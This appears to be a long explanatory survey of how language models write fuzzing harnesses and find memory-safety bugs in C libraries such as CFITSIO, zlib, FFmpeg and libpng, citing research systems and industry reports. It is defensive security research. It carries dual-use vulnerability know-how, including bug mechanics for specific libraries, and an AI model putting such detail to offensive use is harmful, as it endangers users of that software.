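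A harness can meet these criteria and still not be useful. When the researchers fuzzed each HarnessAgent harness for an hour, coverage of the target function grew for 75% of them, and 12.5% never reached the function.

HarnessAgent also wrote harnesses for the latest releases of 11 libraries, six of which handle images, video or related data. A model chose up to 300 functions per library that looked relevant to security, and each harness ran for an hour. The harnesses found 15 real bugs and produced 43 false crashes. Three of the bugs were in Exiv2, two in Little-CMS and one in the image library libjpeg-turbo. Five of these six are heap buffer overflows (overruns of memory that a program allocates while it runs), and the other makes the program run out of memory. The developers have fixed all six.

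In the video libraries libaom and libvpx, 461 harnesses found nothing. One hour of fuzzing is short for a video codec, so this isn't strong evidence that the code is free of bugs. It suggests that covering hundreds of internal functions is not enough to find bugs quickly in libraries as well tested as these.

### A model inside fixed procedures

*Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), from the Polish computer emergency response team CERT Polska, takes the idea of a fixed sequence of steps further. It describes fuzzlab, a research prototype in which ordinary Python code decides when to call the model, which harnesses get more computing time, and when to stop. The model has limited jobs, such as writing a harness, proposing a repair, judging whether a crash is genuine, and watching for signs of trouble like a sudden drop in coverage.

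OSS-Fuzz-Gen looks mainly for functions with low coverage, while Fuzzlab ranks functions by how likely they are to contain a bug. Fuzzlab extracts several dozen features of each function, including how heavily it uses risky memory operations and how often developers have changed it. Three conventional machine-learning models, trained on earlier results, use these features to produce the ranking. The language model then writes harnesses for the functions near the top.

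The system then fuzzes in cycles, ten by default. After each cycle, it gives more time to harnesses that are still finding new paths and less to those that have stopped. If a harness crashes immediately, finds no paths, or stalls in the first 30% of its time, the language model receives the error messages and coverage history and rewrites it. This addresses a weakness of short acceptance tests, where a harness that passes once is not checked again.

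In three weeks of April and May 2026, fuzzlab ran 2,786 harnesses on 50 open-source projects. It reduced more than 100,000 crashes to 696 unique ones and classed 550 of them as genuine. Since the language model does much of the classification, the number of confirmed bugs may be quite different. CERT Polska names two of the affected programs. One is VirtualBox, where Oracle has since fixed a flaw that could have let software escape from a virtual machine. Neither program is a media library, so the results don't show how well the method works on decoders.

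### Rules about which calls belong together

A harness for a single internal function can miss bugs that depend on a sequence of calls, but a harness that calls several functions can easily combine them incorrectly. In the compression library Snappy, for example, a program must get the uncompressed length of some data before it calls one of the decompression functions. A harness that skips this step still compiles, but any crash that results is an error in the harness, not a bug in Snappy. Combining functions at random is also impractical, because Snappy's 15 functions allow 32,768 selections.

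*SCHEDUZZ* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) first gives a model the library's header files and asks for two kinds of rule about pairs of functions. Under one kind, a harness that contains the first function must also contain the second, as with opening and closing a file. Under the other, the two must not appear together. The system adds constraints from the functions' data types, which it extracts by ordinary code analysis. A logic program then finds the groups of at most five functions that satisfy all the rules and constraints.

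The model then writes harnesses for selected groups. Scheduzz rejects a harness that leaves out a required function, doesn't compile, or crashes within 15 seconds. It keeps generating new harnesses while it fuzzes the accepted ones, and it tends to give computing time to those with the most coverage per unit of time used.

The researchers checked 228 of the model's rules by hand and judged 31 wrong, but the harnesses still depend heavily on the rules. Without the rules, average coverage across the tests fell from 57% to 39%, and the number of harnesses that crashed early rose from 8,121 to 14,036. In libpng, the standard library for PNG images, coverage fell from 64% to 19%.

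For each library, Scheduzz ran for 24 hours on 16 processor cores with a budget of $5 in model fees. It used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. The baselines were OSS-Fuzz's hand-written harnesses and two earlier systems that use language models, PromptFuzz and CKGFuzzer. The table gives the percentage of branches covered in the libraries that handle images, video or colour.

| Library | Scheduzz | PromptFuzz | CKGFuzzer | OSS-Fuzz |
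|---|---|---|---|---|
| libaom (AV1 video) | 46.4 | 25.6 | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| libvpx (VP8 and VP9 video) | 51.2 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 13.3 |
| libpng | 63.7 | 50.5 | 52.8 | 25.4 |
| libtiff | 55.6 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 40.6 |
| libjpeg-turbo | 51.0 | 47.3 | 47.6 | 56.4 |
| Little-CMS (colour management) | 52.7 | 42.5 | 44.1 | 34.6 |

OSS-Fuzz's figures for the two video libraries are very low, probably because both contain encoders, which fuzzing usually neglects. If so, part of Scheduzz's lead comes from code that an untrusted file would seldom reach.

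The hand-written harnesses did better than the generated ones on libjpeg-turbo, where 98% of the model's attempts failed, leaving only 58 harnesses. Some of that library's functions write files, and the generated harnesses filled the disk.

Higher coverage led to few new bugs. Scheduzz counted 34 bugs in the six libraries in the table, but the researchers reported only one of them. They reported 33 across all the libraries they tested, mostly in software unrelated to media.

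### Libraries without source code

All these systems read the source code, which is not always available. Apple, for example, releases ImageIO only as compiled code. Hardgrove and Hastings (2025), in *LibLMFuzz*, tried to get a model to write harnesses without the source. Their system gives Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash a disassembler, which turns compiled code back into readable machine instructions. The model investigates one function at a time and writes a harness for it. The system compiles the harness, runs it for ten seconds, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt.

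The researchers compiled four open-source libraries (cJSON, libmagic, libpcap and libplist) and tested LibLMFuzz on them. The model wrote 1,601 harnesses for 558 functions. Of the harnesses, 1,209 (75.52%) compiled and got through a ten-second run, including at least one for every function.

Running for ten seconds is a weak test of a harness. Compiling a program removes most of the information about data types, so a pointer to a complicated structure can look like any other 64-bit number. For a cJSON function that prints a JSON object, the model wrote a harness that used eight random bytes as the object's address, so the fuzzer could vary only the address and never the object's contents. The researchers expect that many of their harnesses get little further into the code, but their system could not measure branch coverage.

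The choice of libraries also makes the result look better than it is. They are popular open-source projects that were evidently in the model's training data, since it sometimes called functions it hadn't been given. It couldn't do this with a private decoder. None of the four libraries decodes images, sound or video, where the structures passed between functions are often larger.

### Writing files instead of harnesses

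A harness determines which functions receive the fuzzer's data, but it has little influence on whether the data looks like a real file. On sfntly, a font library, Scheduzz did worse than an older method based on unit tests because the library rejected most of the random inputs early. Morales had the same problem with MP4 and solved it by writing a program that generates files. A language model can write that kind of program too.

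Asking a model to generate the test files directly is impractical. Most image, audio and video formats are binary, and general language models produce text. Even if a model could produce a valid JPEG in ten seconds, a million of them would take 115 days, whereas a fuzzer can test a million inputs in minutes.

In *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) have a language model write short Python scripts that create files. Their system, G²FUZZ, needs only the name of a format, such as TIFF. The model lists features that files in this format can have, such as a particular compression method, and writes a script for each. If a script fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. AFL++ then mutates the resulting files.

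The researchers found that asking the model for features worked better than asking for particular arrangements of bytes. Python's image libraries offer features as simple, documented options, so a TIFF file with LZW compression takes about three lines of code. The libraries also handle the sizes and offsets.

When AFL++ stops finding new paths, G²FUZZ prompts the model again. It either requests a version of an existing script with an additional feature, or shows the model a change that worked on another script and requests a similar change. The generated files become more complicated over time, and the system calls the model only occasionally. A 24-hour run cost less than $0.20 with GPT-3.5 and less than $13 with GPT-4.

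On ten programs that read images, audio, video and documents, the GPT-4 version of G²FUZZ reached 59,642 edges (jumps from one block of code to another), compared with 44,205 for the best of four AFL++ configurations. More than three quarters of the difference came from FFmpeg, where G²FUZZ reached 34,218 edges and AFL++ reached 22,099. On a tool that reads JPEG 2000 and similar images, G²FUZZ reached 3,825 edges, compared with 2,189 for AFL++. It reached only 11% more edges than AFL++ on a TIFF tool, and no more on mp3gain, which adjusts the volume of MP3 files.

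Across all ten programs, G²FUZZ found 143 distinct bugs, while the best AFL++ configuration found 111. Only one of the 143 was in FFmpeg, despite the 12,000 extra edges there. In the then-latest versions of the programs, G²FUZZ found ten bugs and AFL++ found five.

FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, runs every fuzzer with the same harnesses, so a test there separates the effect of the files from that of the harness. G²FUZZ had the best average rank across 11 programs, 2.15, followed by AFL++ at 2.79. With the harness for decoding Vorbis audio, G²FUZZ covered more code in 15 minutes than any other fuzzer did in 23 hours. It had spent a few minutes generating files beforehand, but giving AFL++ an extra 15 minutes did not change its median coverage.

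The method depends heavily on existing software for writing each format. Of the 34 formats the researchers tried, 23 had a Python library that could create files directly, and for eight the model had to write the bytes from scratch. G²FUZZ did worse than a rival fuzzer on programs that read ZIP files, which the researchers attributed to the limited Python libraries for that format. New or obscure media formats could have the same problem. G²FUZZ also doesn't write harnesses, so a neglected decoder would still need one.

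## Old parsers tested with harnesses an assistant wrote

The systems in the previous section work through hundreds of functions and cover no single library in depth. An engineer who cares about one library can ask a coding assistant for a harness. Doyensec's *CFITSIO Fuzzing*, published in April 2026, describes this approach in detail. An engineer at the security firm fuzzed an astronomy library twice, first without an assistant and then with GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming.

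The library, CFITSIO, reads and writes FITS files, the standard format for astronomical images. NASA, the European Space Agency and astronomers elsewhere created FITS in the late 1970s so that observatories with incompatible computers could exchange telescope pictures. It has since grown to hold tables, compressed image tiles, time series and calibration data, and software must still open the oldest files. CFITSIO is the most complete of several libraries that support the format, and many astronomy programs use it. Doyensec doesn't give the age of the faulty code, which may be much younger than the format.

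### Two campaigns against CFITSIO

The first campaign followed the usual AFL++ routine of a harness, a corpus and some tuning. The engineer built the corpus from personal photos of the night sky and some public samples. Several fuzzing sessions over two weeks led to six bug reports, and HEASARC, the NASA center that maintains CFITSIO, fixed the bugs quickly. The corpus was probably a weak point because amateur photos use only a small part of the FITS format. The engineer thought more specialized files would greatly improve coverage.

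The second campaign used version 4.6.3, which included those fixes, and concentrated on a different part of the library, the Extended Filename Syntax. This syntax lets a file name end with instructions in square brackets, which can cut out part of an image, keep only certain rows of a table, or compute a new column from existing ones. CFITSIO has a separate parser for each kind of instruction and carries out the instructions before the application receives any data.

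An attacker reaches this code through the file name, so a hostile image with an ordinary name wouldn't get there. But an application may accept file names from strangers, and its developers may not realize that CFITSIO's usual function for opening files interprets brackets in the name. The library has another function that doesn't.

GPT-5-Codex wrote the harness, which reads a string from a file, passes it to CFITSIO's usual opening function in read-only mode, and exits. That one call does all the parsing, so a short harness could reach most of the language. The model didn't have to prepare complicated arguments or put a series of calls in the right order.

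The fuzzer's random instructions created files all over the disk and repeatedly destroyed the sample image. The damage also makes a fuzzer unreliable, since the same input can behave differently once an earlier one has damaged the image. The engineer found the problem easy to fix. GPT-5-Codex then read the specification and the source code and made a dictionary of the language's keywords for the fuzzer to insert.

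The fuzzer produced crashes within hours. A few days later, the engineer ran AFLtriage, a tool that groups crashes by cause, and found that just three bugs accounted for all of them. Coverage had almost stopped growing, and the fuzzer couldn't reach even fairly simple code.

### Three bugs in the way

A program stops at its first crash, so a bug early in a parser keeps the inputs that trigger it from testing the code after it. If the bug stops 99 of every 100 inputs that get that far, the later code receives 1% of the testing it would otherwise get. AFL++ also sets crashing inputs aside instead of mutating them further. AddressSanitizer can make the problem worse, because it also ends the run at small errors that the program would otherwise survive.

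The engineer gave GPT-5-Codex the source code, the crash reports and the crashing inputs. Within seconds, it explained the cause of each crash, including the function involved and the assumption that had failed. The engineer then asked for patches, applied them, rebuilt the library, and restarted the fuzzer with the results it had already collected. According to Doyensec, this "completely unblocked" the fuzzing.

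The harness was the same before and after, so the restart was due to the patches. Doyensec doesn't publish coverage figures for the two runs, and the second lasted longer, so some of the later crashes might have appeared if the first run had continued. But coverage had barely moved for days, and much was unlikely to change while the three bugs remained.

An experienced C programmer could have written the three patches by hand. The assistant made this quicker, which mattered more as the number of bugs grew. After another two weeks of fuzzing, the engineer grouped the crashes again, ran a few manual experiments, and then automated the repairs. For each crash, GPT-5-Codex proposed a patch based on the crash report and the source code. The pipeline applied it, rebuilt CFITSIO with AddressSanitizer, and ran the crashing input again to check that the crash was gone and that the patch hadn't caused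 a memory leak. Some patches fixed an overflow but introduced a leak, so the model had to try again.

The engineer repeated the process several times and found 16 distinct vulnerabilities. Most came from the way C handles text. Some functions checked the wrong length before appending to a string. Others kept using a buffer's old address after the program had enlarged and moved the buffer, or made arithmetic errors when calculating array sizes.

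AFL++ found every crashing input, and AddressSanitizer detected the illegal memory accesses and tested the patches. GPT-5-Codex wrote the harness, the dictionary and the patches, and explained the crashes. It always started from a crash, so it didn't have to find a bug by itself. The engineer chose the library and the filename syntax, decided when to stop and group the crashes, looked over the patches, and reported the results to NASA.

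The assistant may not be the reason the engineer found 16 bugs with it and six without it. The second campaign tested different code and ran for longer, and the engineer already had a working setup. A language parser that few people had thought of as a target may also contain more bugs. The second campaign started after HEASARC had fixed the first six, so the two totals don't overlap.

Patching while fuzzing means the fuzzer no longer tests the version that people use. If a patch rejects too much, it can keep the fuzzer from reaching valid code, where the remaining bugs will stay hidden. If the patch contains a mistake, the fuzzer may report a bug that exists only in the patched version. Rerunning one crashing input doesn't reliably detect either problem. The engineer thought the patches looked solid but admitted that such limited testing had very likely let some functional errors through,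 and didn't have enough real FITS files to check.

NASA's maintainers could check the findings using the patches, crash files and explanations they received on 17 November 2025. They applied some of the patches unchanged and wrote their own fixes for other bugs. They told Doyensec that even the patches they didn't use helped illustrate the problem.

The engineer didn't try to exploit any of the bugs. A quick look at the stack overflows suggested that using them to take over a program might be difficult, because CFITSIO's functions set aside very large areas of stack memory. But the library runs on so many systems that some probably lack basic protections.

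Doyensec's engineer has no plans to continue the campaign and expects that many memory errors remain in old code like this library. The campaign could only find errors that caused a crash or triggered a sanitizer. Doyensec separately found logical errors in the filename syntax, where the code does the wrong thing without accessing memory incorrectly.

### A length check that leaves out a length

Doyensec explains one of the 16 bugs in detail. When a file name contains conditions on which rows of a table to keep, CFITSIO collects them in a fixed-size buffer. If the buffer already holds a condition, the code puts brackets around the next one, which takes four extra characters. Before it adds anything, it checks whether there is room. With simpler names, the check looks like this:

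`used + (added + first ? 4 : 0) > limit`

Here `used` is the number of characters already in the buffer and `added` is the length of the new condition. `first` is the first character in the buffer, or zero if the buffer is empty. In C, `x ? 4 : 0` gives 4 if `x` is nonzero and 0 otherwise.

The developer meant to add the two lengths, plus four if the buffer already held something, and to reject the name if the total exceeded the limit. A comment above the line explains the extra four characters. But in C, addition takes precedence over the conditional operator, so the part in parentheses is evaluated as `(added + first) ? 4 : 0`. The new condition has some length, so the sum is not zero and the result is always 4, which leaves the length of the new condition out of the total.

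Suppose the limit is 1,000, the buffer holds 300 characters, and the new condition has 900. The developer meant to check 300 + 900 + 4 = 1,204, which is too long. C instead calculates 300 + 4 = 304, so the check passes. The program then writes about 200 characters past the limit, over other data on the stack.

Doyensec gives a slightly different explanation, which isn't quite right for the line it prints. It puts the whole sum to the left of the question mark, so that C would compare 4 with the limit and the check would never reject anything. But the count of characters already in the buffer is outside the parentheses, so C still includes it in the comparison, and the check does work when the buffer is almost full. The error makes little difference to security, since a long condition still gets through whenever the buffer has more room.

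The repaired check is:

`used + (added - 1) + (first ? 4 : 0) > limit`

The parentheses now contain only the choice between 4 and 0, so the length of the new condition counts in full. The fix also subtracts one from that length, presumably because CFITSIO doesn't copy the character that marks the start of the condition.

People easily miss this mistake because the line looks right and works for file names of normal length. A fuzzer can find it just by making a condition long enough, and AFL++ often lengthens inputs by repeating blocks of them.

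GPT-5-Codex identified the precedence error straight away when given the crashing input, the crash report and the source file. The crash report had already narrowed the search to a few lines. Finding the same error by reading the library without a crash would be much harder.

### A fuzzing lab for zlib

In the CFITSIO campaign, the engineer decided to fuzz and chose what to fuzz. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (July 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.5-Cyber, a newer model from OpenAI for security work, made much of the plan itself. Trail of Bits is a security company that works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a project to find and fix bugs in more than 30 open-source projects before attackers with similar models can use them.

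The target was zlib, a compression library first released in 1995 that decompresses the pixels in PNG images, among many other uses. Programmers have reviewed it thoroughly, and OSS-Fuzz already has a harness for it. A new memory error in zlib would therefore be more surprising than one in CFITSIO, and it could affect far more software.

The engineers asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to find one class of bug that is especially dangerous in compression libraries, without telling it how. They ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a feature that keeps the goal in place through a long session. Trail of Bits reports that the model judged reading the source a poor use of tokens, because so many people had already read it, and built fuzzing tools instead. Earlier models given the same goal tended to read the code and report whatever looked suspicious.

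Over the next several hours, the model compiled zlib with AddressSanitizer and with a second sanitizer that detects other kinds of undefined behavior, such as arithmetic overflow. It used zlib's own edge-case tests to guide the starting corpus and wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points. It also built several versions of the library with different compile-time options, because the default build leaves out some of zlib's code and a fuzzer can't reach code that isn't compiled.

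Trail of Bits says that the existing OSS-Fuzz harness passes random inputs to one family of zlib's functions. The model's most successful harness reached valid states that random input alone doesn't produce. This resembles the dav1d bug, which OSS-Fuzz missed because its harness never put the decoder in the right conditions. In both cases, the fuzzer was already running the library's code.

The run led to "multiple findings". In July 2026, the zlib developers were still working on fixes, so Trail of Bits had not published the number of bugs, their severity or their age. It is also unclear how many zlib users the bugs affect, because some of the dozen entry points belong to extras that come with zlib's source code, such as MiniZip, which handles ZIP archives. Many programs that use zlib don't include these extras.

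The model also found a crash that could happen only if the calling program set up the library in an extremely unlikely way. It recorded the crash as unreachable instead of counting it as a result, and continued. Trail of Bits considers this kind of judgment the hard part of the work, and says that weaker models often report crashes that can't happen in practice.

Trail of Bits says building such a lab would have taken a skilled researcher weeks, but it didn't time anyone doing it. It also concludes that lack of expertise, which used to keep most attackers from running campaigns like this, is no longer a barrier. A single campaign run by experts is fairly weak evidence for that, because they chose the library and the kind of bug and gave the model strict rules on what counted as a reportable finding. Trail of Bits says that without such rules an agent will produce "mountains of noise". Still,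 rules are easier to copy than years of experience, so the barrier is probably lower, even if it hasn't disappeared.

In the tests of HarnessAgent and Sherpa, a fixed sequence of steps worked better than letting the model plan its own fuzzing. But GPT-5.5-Cyber, a much stronger model, apparently did well with only a goal. Trail of Bits didn't run a fixed pipeline on zlib for comparison, so one might have found the same bugs for less money.

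### A division by zero in FFmpeg

In August 2026, a bug in FFmpeg reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, because somebody had found it with an AI-written fuzzer. The bug is a division by zero in the demuxer for VPK, an audio format from PlayStation games. It crashes the program but doesn't corrupt memory.

FFmpeg dates from 2000. Google (2014) announced that two of its engineers had been fuzzing FFmpeg for more than two years, first on 500 processor cores and later on 2,000. By then FFmpeg's developers had made over a thousand fixes as a result. The announcement came almost three years before OSS-Fuzz started.

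The VPK demuxer is newer, and it has had similar bugs before. FFmpeg's *VPK files cause floating point exception* (2015) records a crash that developers fixed that November. Unix systems also report a floating point exception when a program divides an integer by zero. FFmpeg's *fpe on vpk seek* (2021) records another crash, also fixed, that occurred when a program jumped to a different position in a file. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter linked the code behind the 2026 report to a change that a person had made seven years earlier.

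The AI-written fuzzer found a bug that was already known. Michajłow (2024), in *[PATCH] avformat/vpk*, proposed a two-line fix for a division by zero that OSS-Fuzz had found in the same function. The demuxer checks a number when it opens the file, but another part of FFmpeg can later reset the number to zero. The program then crashes when the demuxer divides by it.

The developers disagreed about where the error was. The proposed fix would have checked the number again before dividing. Niedermayer (2024), in the same discussion, thought the reset was wrong because it destroyed a valid value that nothing would restore. Adding a check to the demuxer would stop this crash but leave the reset in place, and other demuxers might be relying on similar values. By early November 2024, OSS-Fuzz had made its report public because the deadline had passed.

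In April 2026, someone else sent FFmpeg a patch for the same division, after finding it with libFuzzer and AddressSanitizer. Commenters on Hacker News said nobody had merged it. At least three fuzzing efforts had apparently found the fault by August, and it had been public since 2024. The AI-written fuzzer shows that an inexpensive tool can reach this bug, but not that it can reach anything OSS-Fuzz can't.

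The crash depended on how the harness called the library. When Niedermayer gave the crashing file to the ordinary ffmpeg program in 2024, it didn't crash. Michajłow replied that the program would have to call FFmpeg's functions in a particular way to trigger the crash. A harness can cause a crash like that itself, but this one called the functions in a legitimate order, and Niedermayer thought the library had damaged its own data.

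Commenters mostly agreed that the bug was minor. One wrote that an attacker could use it only to stop the program and that no real file would trigger it. A service that converts strangers' videos could restart FFmpeg after the crash. Another commenter suggested building FFmpeg with only the formats one expects to receive. An unfixed bug in the demuxer for an obscure game format then can't cause trouble.

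The reporter had an AI-written fuzzer but did not send a fix, and some commenters complained that this made work for the maintainers. The reporter answered that a bug report only has to prove that a fault exists, but a fix has to be correct, and the developers know their code best. The long argument over the reset supports the reporter's view. Doyensec's patches were useful to NASA partly because most of the CFITSIO bugs had an obvious cause in one function.

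FFmpeg's developers already had more reports than they could comfortably handle. In *fuzzer and security issues*, Niedermayer (2025) wrote that a surge of new reports was affecting the release schedule, and counted 17 open security vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz. With that backlog, a harmless crash in a rare format can easily wait for years. As fuzzers take less effort to write, the backlog will grow unless bugs also become easier to fix.

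### FuzzingBrain's bugs in C libraries

CFITSIO, zlib and the VPK demuxer are individual targets that someone chose to write about. The FuzzingBrain team has tried model-written harnesses on a larger and more varied set of projects. It came fourth in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for systems that find and repair software vulnerabilities automatically. After the final in August 2025, the team used its system on open-source software, and by February 2026 it had reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36.

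The team picks widely used projects with gaps in their fuzzing, preferring C and C++ code that handles data from a network. A language model examines each library's functions and writes harnesses for those that matter to security. The team then fuzzes each target for at least 20 hours with libFuzzer and AddressSanitizer. Before reporting a crash, the team checks that the harness is correct and uses the library properly, and that an attacker could supply the same data to a real program.

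FuzzingBrain says these checks kept false positives below 5%. That figure must rest partly on the team's own judgment, because maintainers hadn't confirmed 19 of the 62 reports. Some of the confirmed ones also aren't what most people would call a vulnerability. Judging by the function names, two of six problems in the printing system CUPS seem to be errors in the project's own fuzz harnesses, which don't run when someone prints a document.

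The harnesses may not have found everything else in the list either. One entry is a flaw in curl that could let a connection skip authentication, and another is a faulty redirect in the CUPS login process. The developers have fixed both. Neither is a memory error that AddressSanitizer could detect, and FuzzingBrain doesn't explain how it found them. Either its harnesses included special checks, or the model or a person noticed the problems in the code.

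The memory errors fit the method better. FuzzingBrain found two in OpenLDAP, a project started in 1998 that many organizations use to manage user accounts. In one, the code that imports directory records could access memory just before a buffer on the stack. The other was a heap buffer overflow in a different parser. The maintainers fixed both. An attacker would need a way to submit records, for example through a bulk import, so the danger depends on how an organization uses OpenLDAP.

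Another bug was in simdutf, which converts text between Unicode encodings and is part of the JavaScript runtimes Node.js and Bun. A function with "safe" in its name read past the end of a buffer when converting certain UTF-16 text to UTF-8. The developers fixed it in version 7.7.2. The project is only a few years old, so the bug was not decades old.

Among image libraries, FuzzingBrain lists two fixed bugs in ImageMagick, which came out in 1990. One is a null-pointer error. In the other, a file could include further files without limit until the program ran out of stack memory. Both are in the code for MSL, ImageMagick's scripting language, rather than in an image decoder, and opening a photo doesn't normally require MSL. The new harnesses may have found less in the image decoders because OSS-Fuzz had already tested them for years. FuzzingBrain also reported problems in a video codec, but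 the codec's developers had not released fixes by February 2026.

The ImageMagick bugs, like those in CFITSIO's filename syntax, were in a small language attached to a media library. People who fuzz image software tend to start with the images. A model can write a harness for the neglected parts almost as easily as for the popular ones, so it has an advantage there even if its harnesses are no better than a person's.

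The team estimates that writing harnesses for 26 projects by hand would have taken weeks. It doesn't say how long people spent checking crashes and writing reports, which may have been most of the work. It also doesn't say how many harnesses the system wrote or how many of them found nothing. The number that found nothing could be large, since HarnessAgent's hundreds of harnesses for video codecs found no bugs.

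## Old bugs found by models that read the code

In the CFITSIO campaign, AFL++ found the crashes and GPT-5-Codex explained them afterwards. Several companies have instead had language models read the source code, pick out a line that may contain a bug, and build an input to test it. Running the program only confirms or rules out the suspected bug.

Reading the code could work well for a bug like the one in libwebp, where a fuzzer would have had to guess about 20 bytes with no feedback. A reader who notices a missing check can work backwards to the bytes that would trigger the bug. But readers also misunderstand code, so a model still needs a compiler, AddressSanitizer and sometimes a harness to catch its mistakes.

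### Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described using Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released the same day, to search open-source projects for bugs. They put the model in a virtual machine with the source code, debuggers, fuzzers and ordinary command-line tools, but gave it no specialized scaffold or instructions for using the tools. They focused on memory-safety bugs because a crash or an AddressSanitizer report can confirm them.

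Claude removed duplicates from the crashes and ranked the rest, and people checked every bug before reporting it. The total was more than 500 bugs that Anthropic rated as high-severity. Some could only crash a program, while others could corrupt its memory, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Carlini and colleagues describe three of the bugs, all fixed, but they chose them to show the advantages of language models over other tools, so the three are not a fair sample of the 500.

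The first bug was in Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files. Claude tried fuzzing it and then analyzing the code directly, but found nothing significant. It then read the project's version history and found a change that had added a bounds check to some font-handling code. The code must have been unsafe before that change, so Claude looked for other places that called the same function. Cyber Security News reported that one of them, in `gdevpsfx.c`, still lacked the check. Claude then built a file that made Ghostscript crash.

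Security researchers have long used past fixes to find similar bugs, because a developer who fixes a mistake in one place often misses copies of it elsewhere. A coverage-guided fuzzer can't use those fixes, because it has no access to what the developers changed or why.

Fuzzing and direct analysis also failed to find bugs in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. Claude then searched the code for calls to functions that often cause bugs, such as `strcat`, which appends one piece of text to another in C without checking whether the result fits. It found several `strcat` calls in a row that appended to the same buffer, which could overflow. Existing fuzzers had rarely executed this code because an input must meet many conditions to reach it.

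The two failed attempts are weak evidence against fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues don't describe the harnesses or the starting corpus, or say how long Claude spent fuzzing, and other fuzzers had already been running on these projects for years. When a model gives up on fuzzing after a short try, the failure shows only that no easy crashes are left.

The third bug was in CGIF, a small library that writes GIF files. GIF compresses pixels with an algorithm called LZW. The encoder starts with a table with one entry for each colour. As it goes through the pixels, it adds each new sequence to the table, and when a sequence comes up again, it writes the sequence's number in place of the pixels. Most pictures contain plenty of repetition, so the compressed data is shorter than the original. CGIF's developers had relied on this when they sized the output buffer.

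The table has a fixed size, however. When it is full, the encoder writes a "clear" code and starts a new one. In a picture with hardly any repetition, the encoder writes about one code per pixel, plus the clear codes, so the compressed data can be larger than the original. When that happened, CGIF wrote the surplus past the end of its buffer.

Carlini and colleagues note that fuzzers could have covered every line and branch of CGIF and still missed this bug. A large ordinary picture runs the same code, because it also fills the table and makes the encoder write clear codes, but it saves enough space elsewhere that the output still fits in the buffer. The researchers were most impressed by how Claude proved the bug was real, which required understanding both LZW and the C code.

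On 20 February 2026, Malcolm told a security mailing list where to find the three fixes (*OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*). CGIF had released its fix in version 0.5.1. Ghostscript and OpenSC had fixed their source code but not yet published a new version, so their latest releases still had the bugs. None of the three bugs seemed to have a CVE. Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers thought the bugs were less important than Anthropic did, and whether the other 500 or so also lacked CVEs.

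### A slice number that meant "no owner"

In April 2026, Anthropic published a second account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which covers a stronger model. In its simple scaffold, the model first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet gets a 5. Separate copies of the model then each take one file, starting with the highest rated.

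Each copy reads the code, thinks of possible vulnerabilities, and runs the program to test them, adding debugging code if needed. It then produces either a bug report with an input that demonstrates the bug or a statement that it found nothing. A final copy reviews the reports and drops those that are correct but trivial. OSS-Fuzz-Gen starts from functions with low coverage, but Anthropic's ranking doesn't use coverage, so the model also examines files that fuzzers have run billions of times.

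One such file is part of FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, one of the most widely used video formats. H.264 divides each frame into macroblocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups them into slices. After a macroblock is decoded, the deblocking filter smooths its edges. The filter sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring macroblock, but it may use them only if both macroblocks are in the same slice. To check this, FFmpeg uses a table that records the slice number for each macroblock position.

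Each table entry is an unsigned 16-bit number, so it can hold values from 0 to 65,535. The slice counter is a 32-bit number, and FFmpeg sets no limit on it. Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with −1 to mark every position as unowned. The entries store −1 as 65,535, so the value that means "no owner" is also a number that a slice can have.

Normal video has a handful of slices per frame, so no slice's number equals the marker, 65,535. Suppose a frame has so many slices that one of them gets that number, and a macroblock in that slice lies at the left edge of the picture. The macroblock has no neighbour on the left, and the table entry for that position still contains the marker. The decoder finds that the marker equals the slice's number, treats the nonexistent neighbour as real, and then writes outside its buffer.

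The use of −1 as a marker dates from 2003, when a developer added the H.264 decoder to FFmpeg. It was harmless until developers reorganized the code in 2010 and turned it into a vulnerability. Anthropic dates the bug from 2010 and calls it 16 years old.

Carlini and colleagues don't consider the bug critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds, and they believe it would be hard to build a working attack on that. They do think its survival points to a qualitative difference between language models and earlier methods, because every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it. However, it is one bug from several hundred runs over FFmpeg that cost roughly ten thousand dollars. The same runs found other bugs, three of which the developers had fixed by version 8.1.

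After learning of the H.264 bug from Anthropic, other people found it again with publicly available models, according to *ffmpeg h 264 decoder slice table sentinel collision*, a report on one such attempt. In that attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched a compiled copy of FFmpeg instead of the source code. At first it didn't connect the counter, the table and the marker. It found the bug on the second attempt, after being given more detailed analysis rules and told to look at H.264 functions. The pattern is evidently recognizable to someone who knows what to look for, but such a test is weak evidence of whether the same tools would have found the bug first.

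In the second attempt, the model read the code without running it and marked the H.264 bug as "plausible-unverified". It gave the same label to an integer overflow that would need vastly more processing threads than anyone uses, and to a 16-bit value that, according to the model's notes, can't overflow. A maintainer who received this list would have had to work out which of the three bugs was real.

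Running the code is a good way to rule out false reports of memory errors. By April 2026, Carlini and colleagues had had no false positives in FFmpeg, because AddressSanitizer checked every claim. They had also sent Mozilla 112 reports of Firefox bugs found with Opus 4.6, and all of the bugs were real. Their false positive rate would presumably be higher for logical errors.

Anthropic's models don't find every bug by reading code. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* is a public record of an out-of-bounds read in one of FFmpeg's ADPCM audio decoders, and it credits Claude with the discovery. Three separate fuzzing runs reproduced the crash, and the record has no analysis of the cause. The fix rejects files in which the data block size is not a multiple of the number of audio channels, a mismatch that a fuzzer can easily produce.

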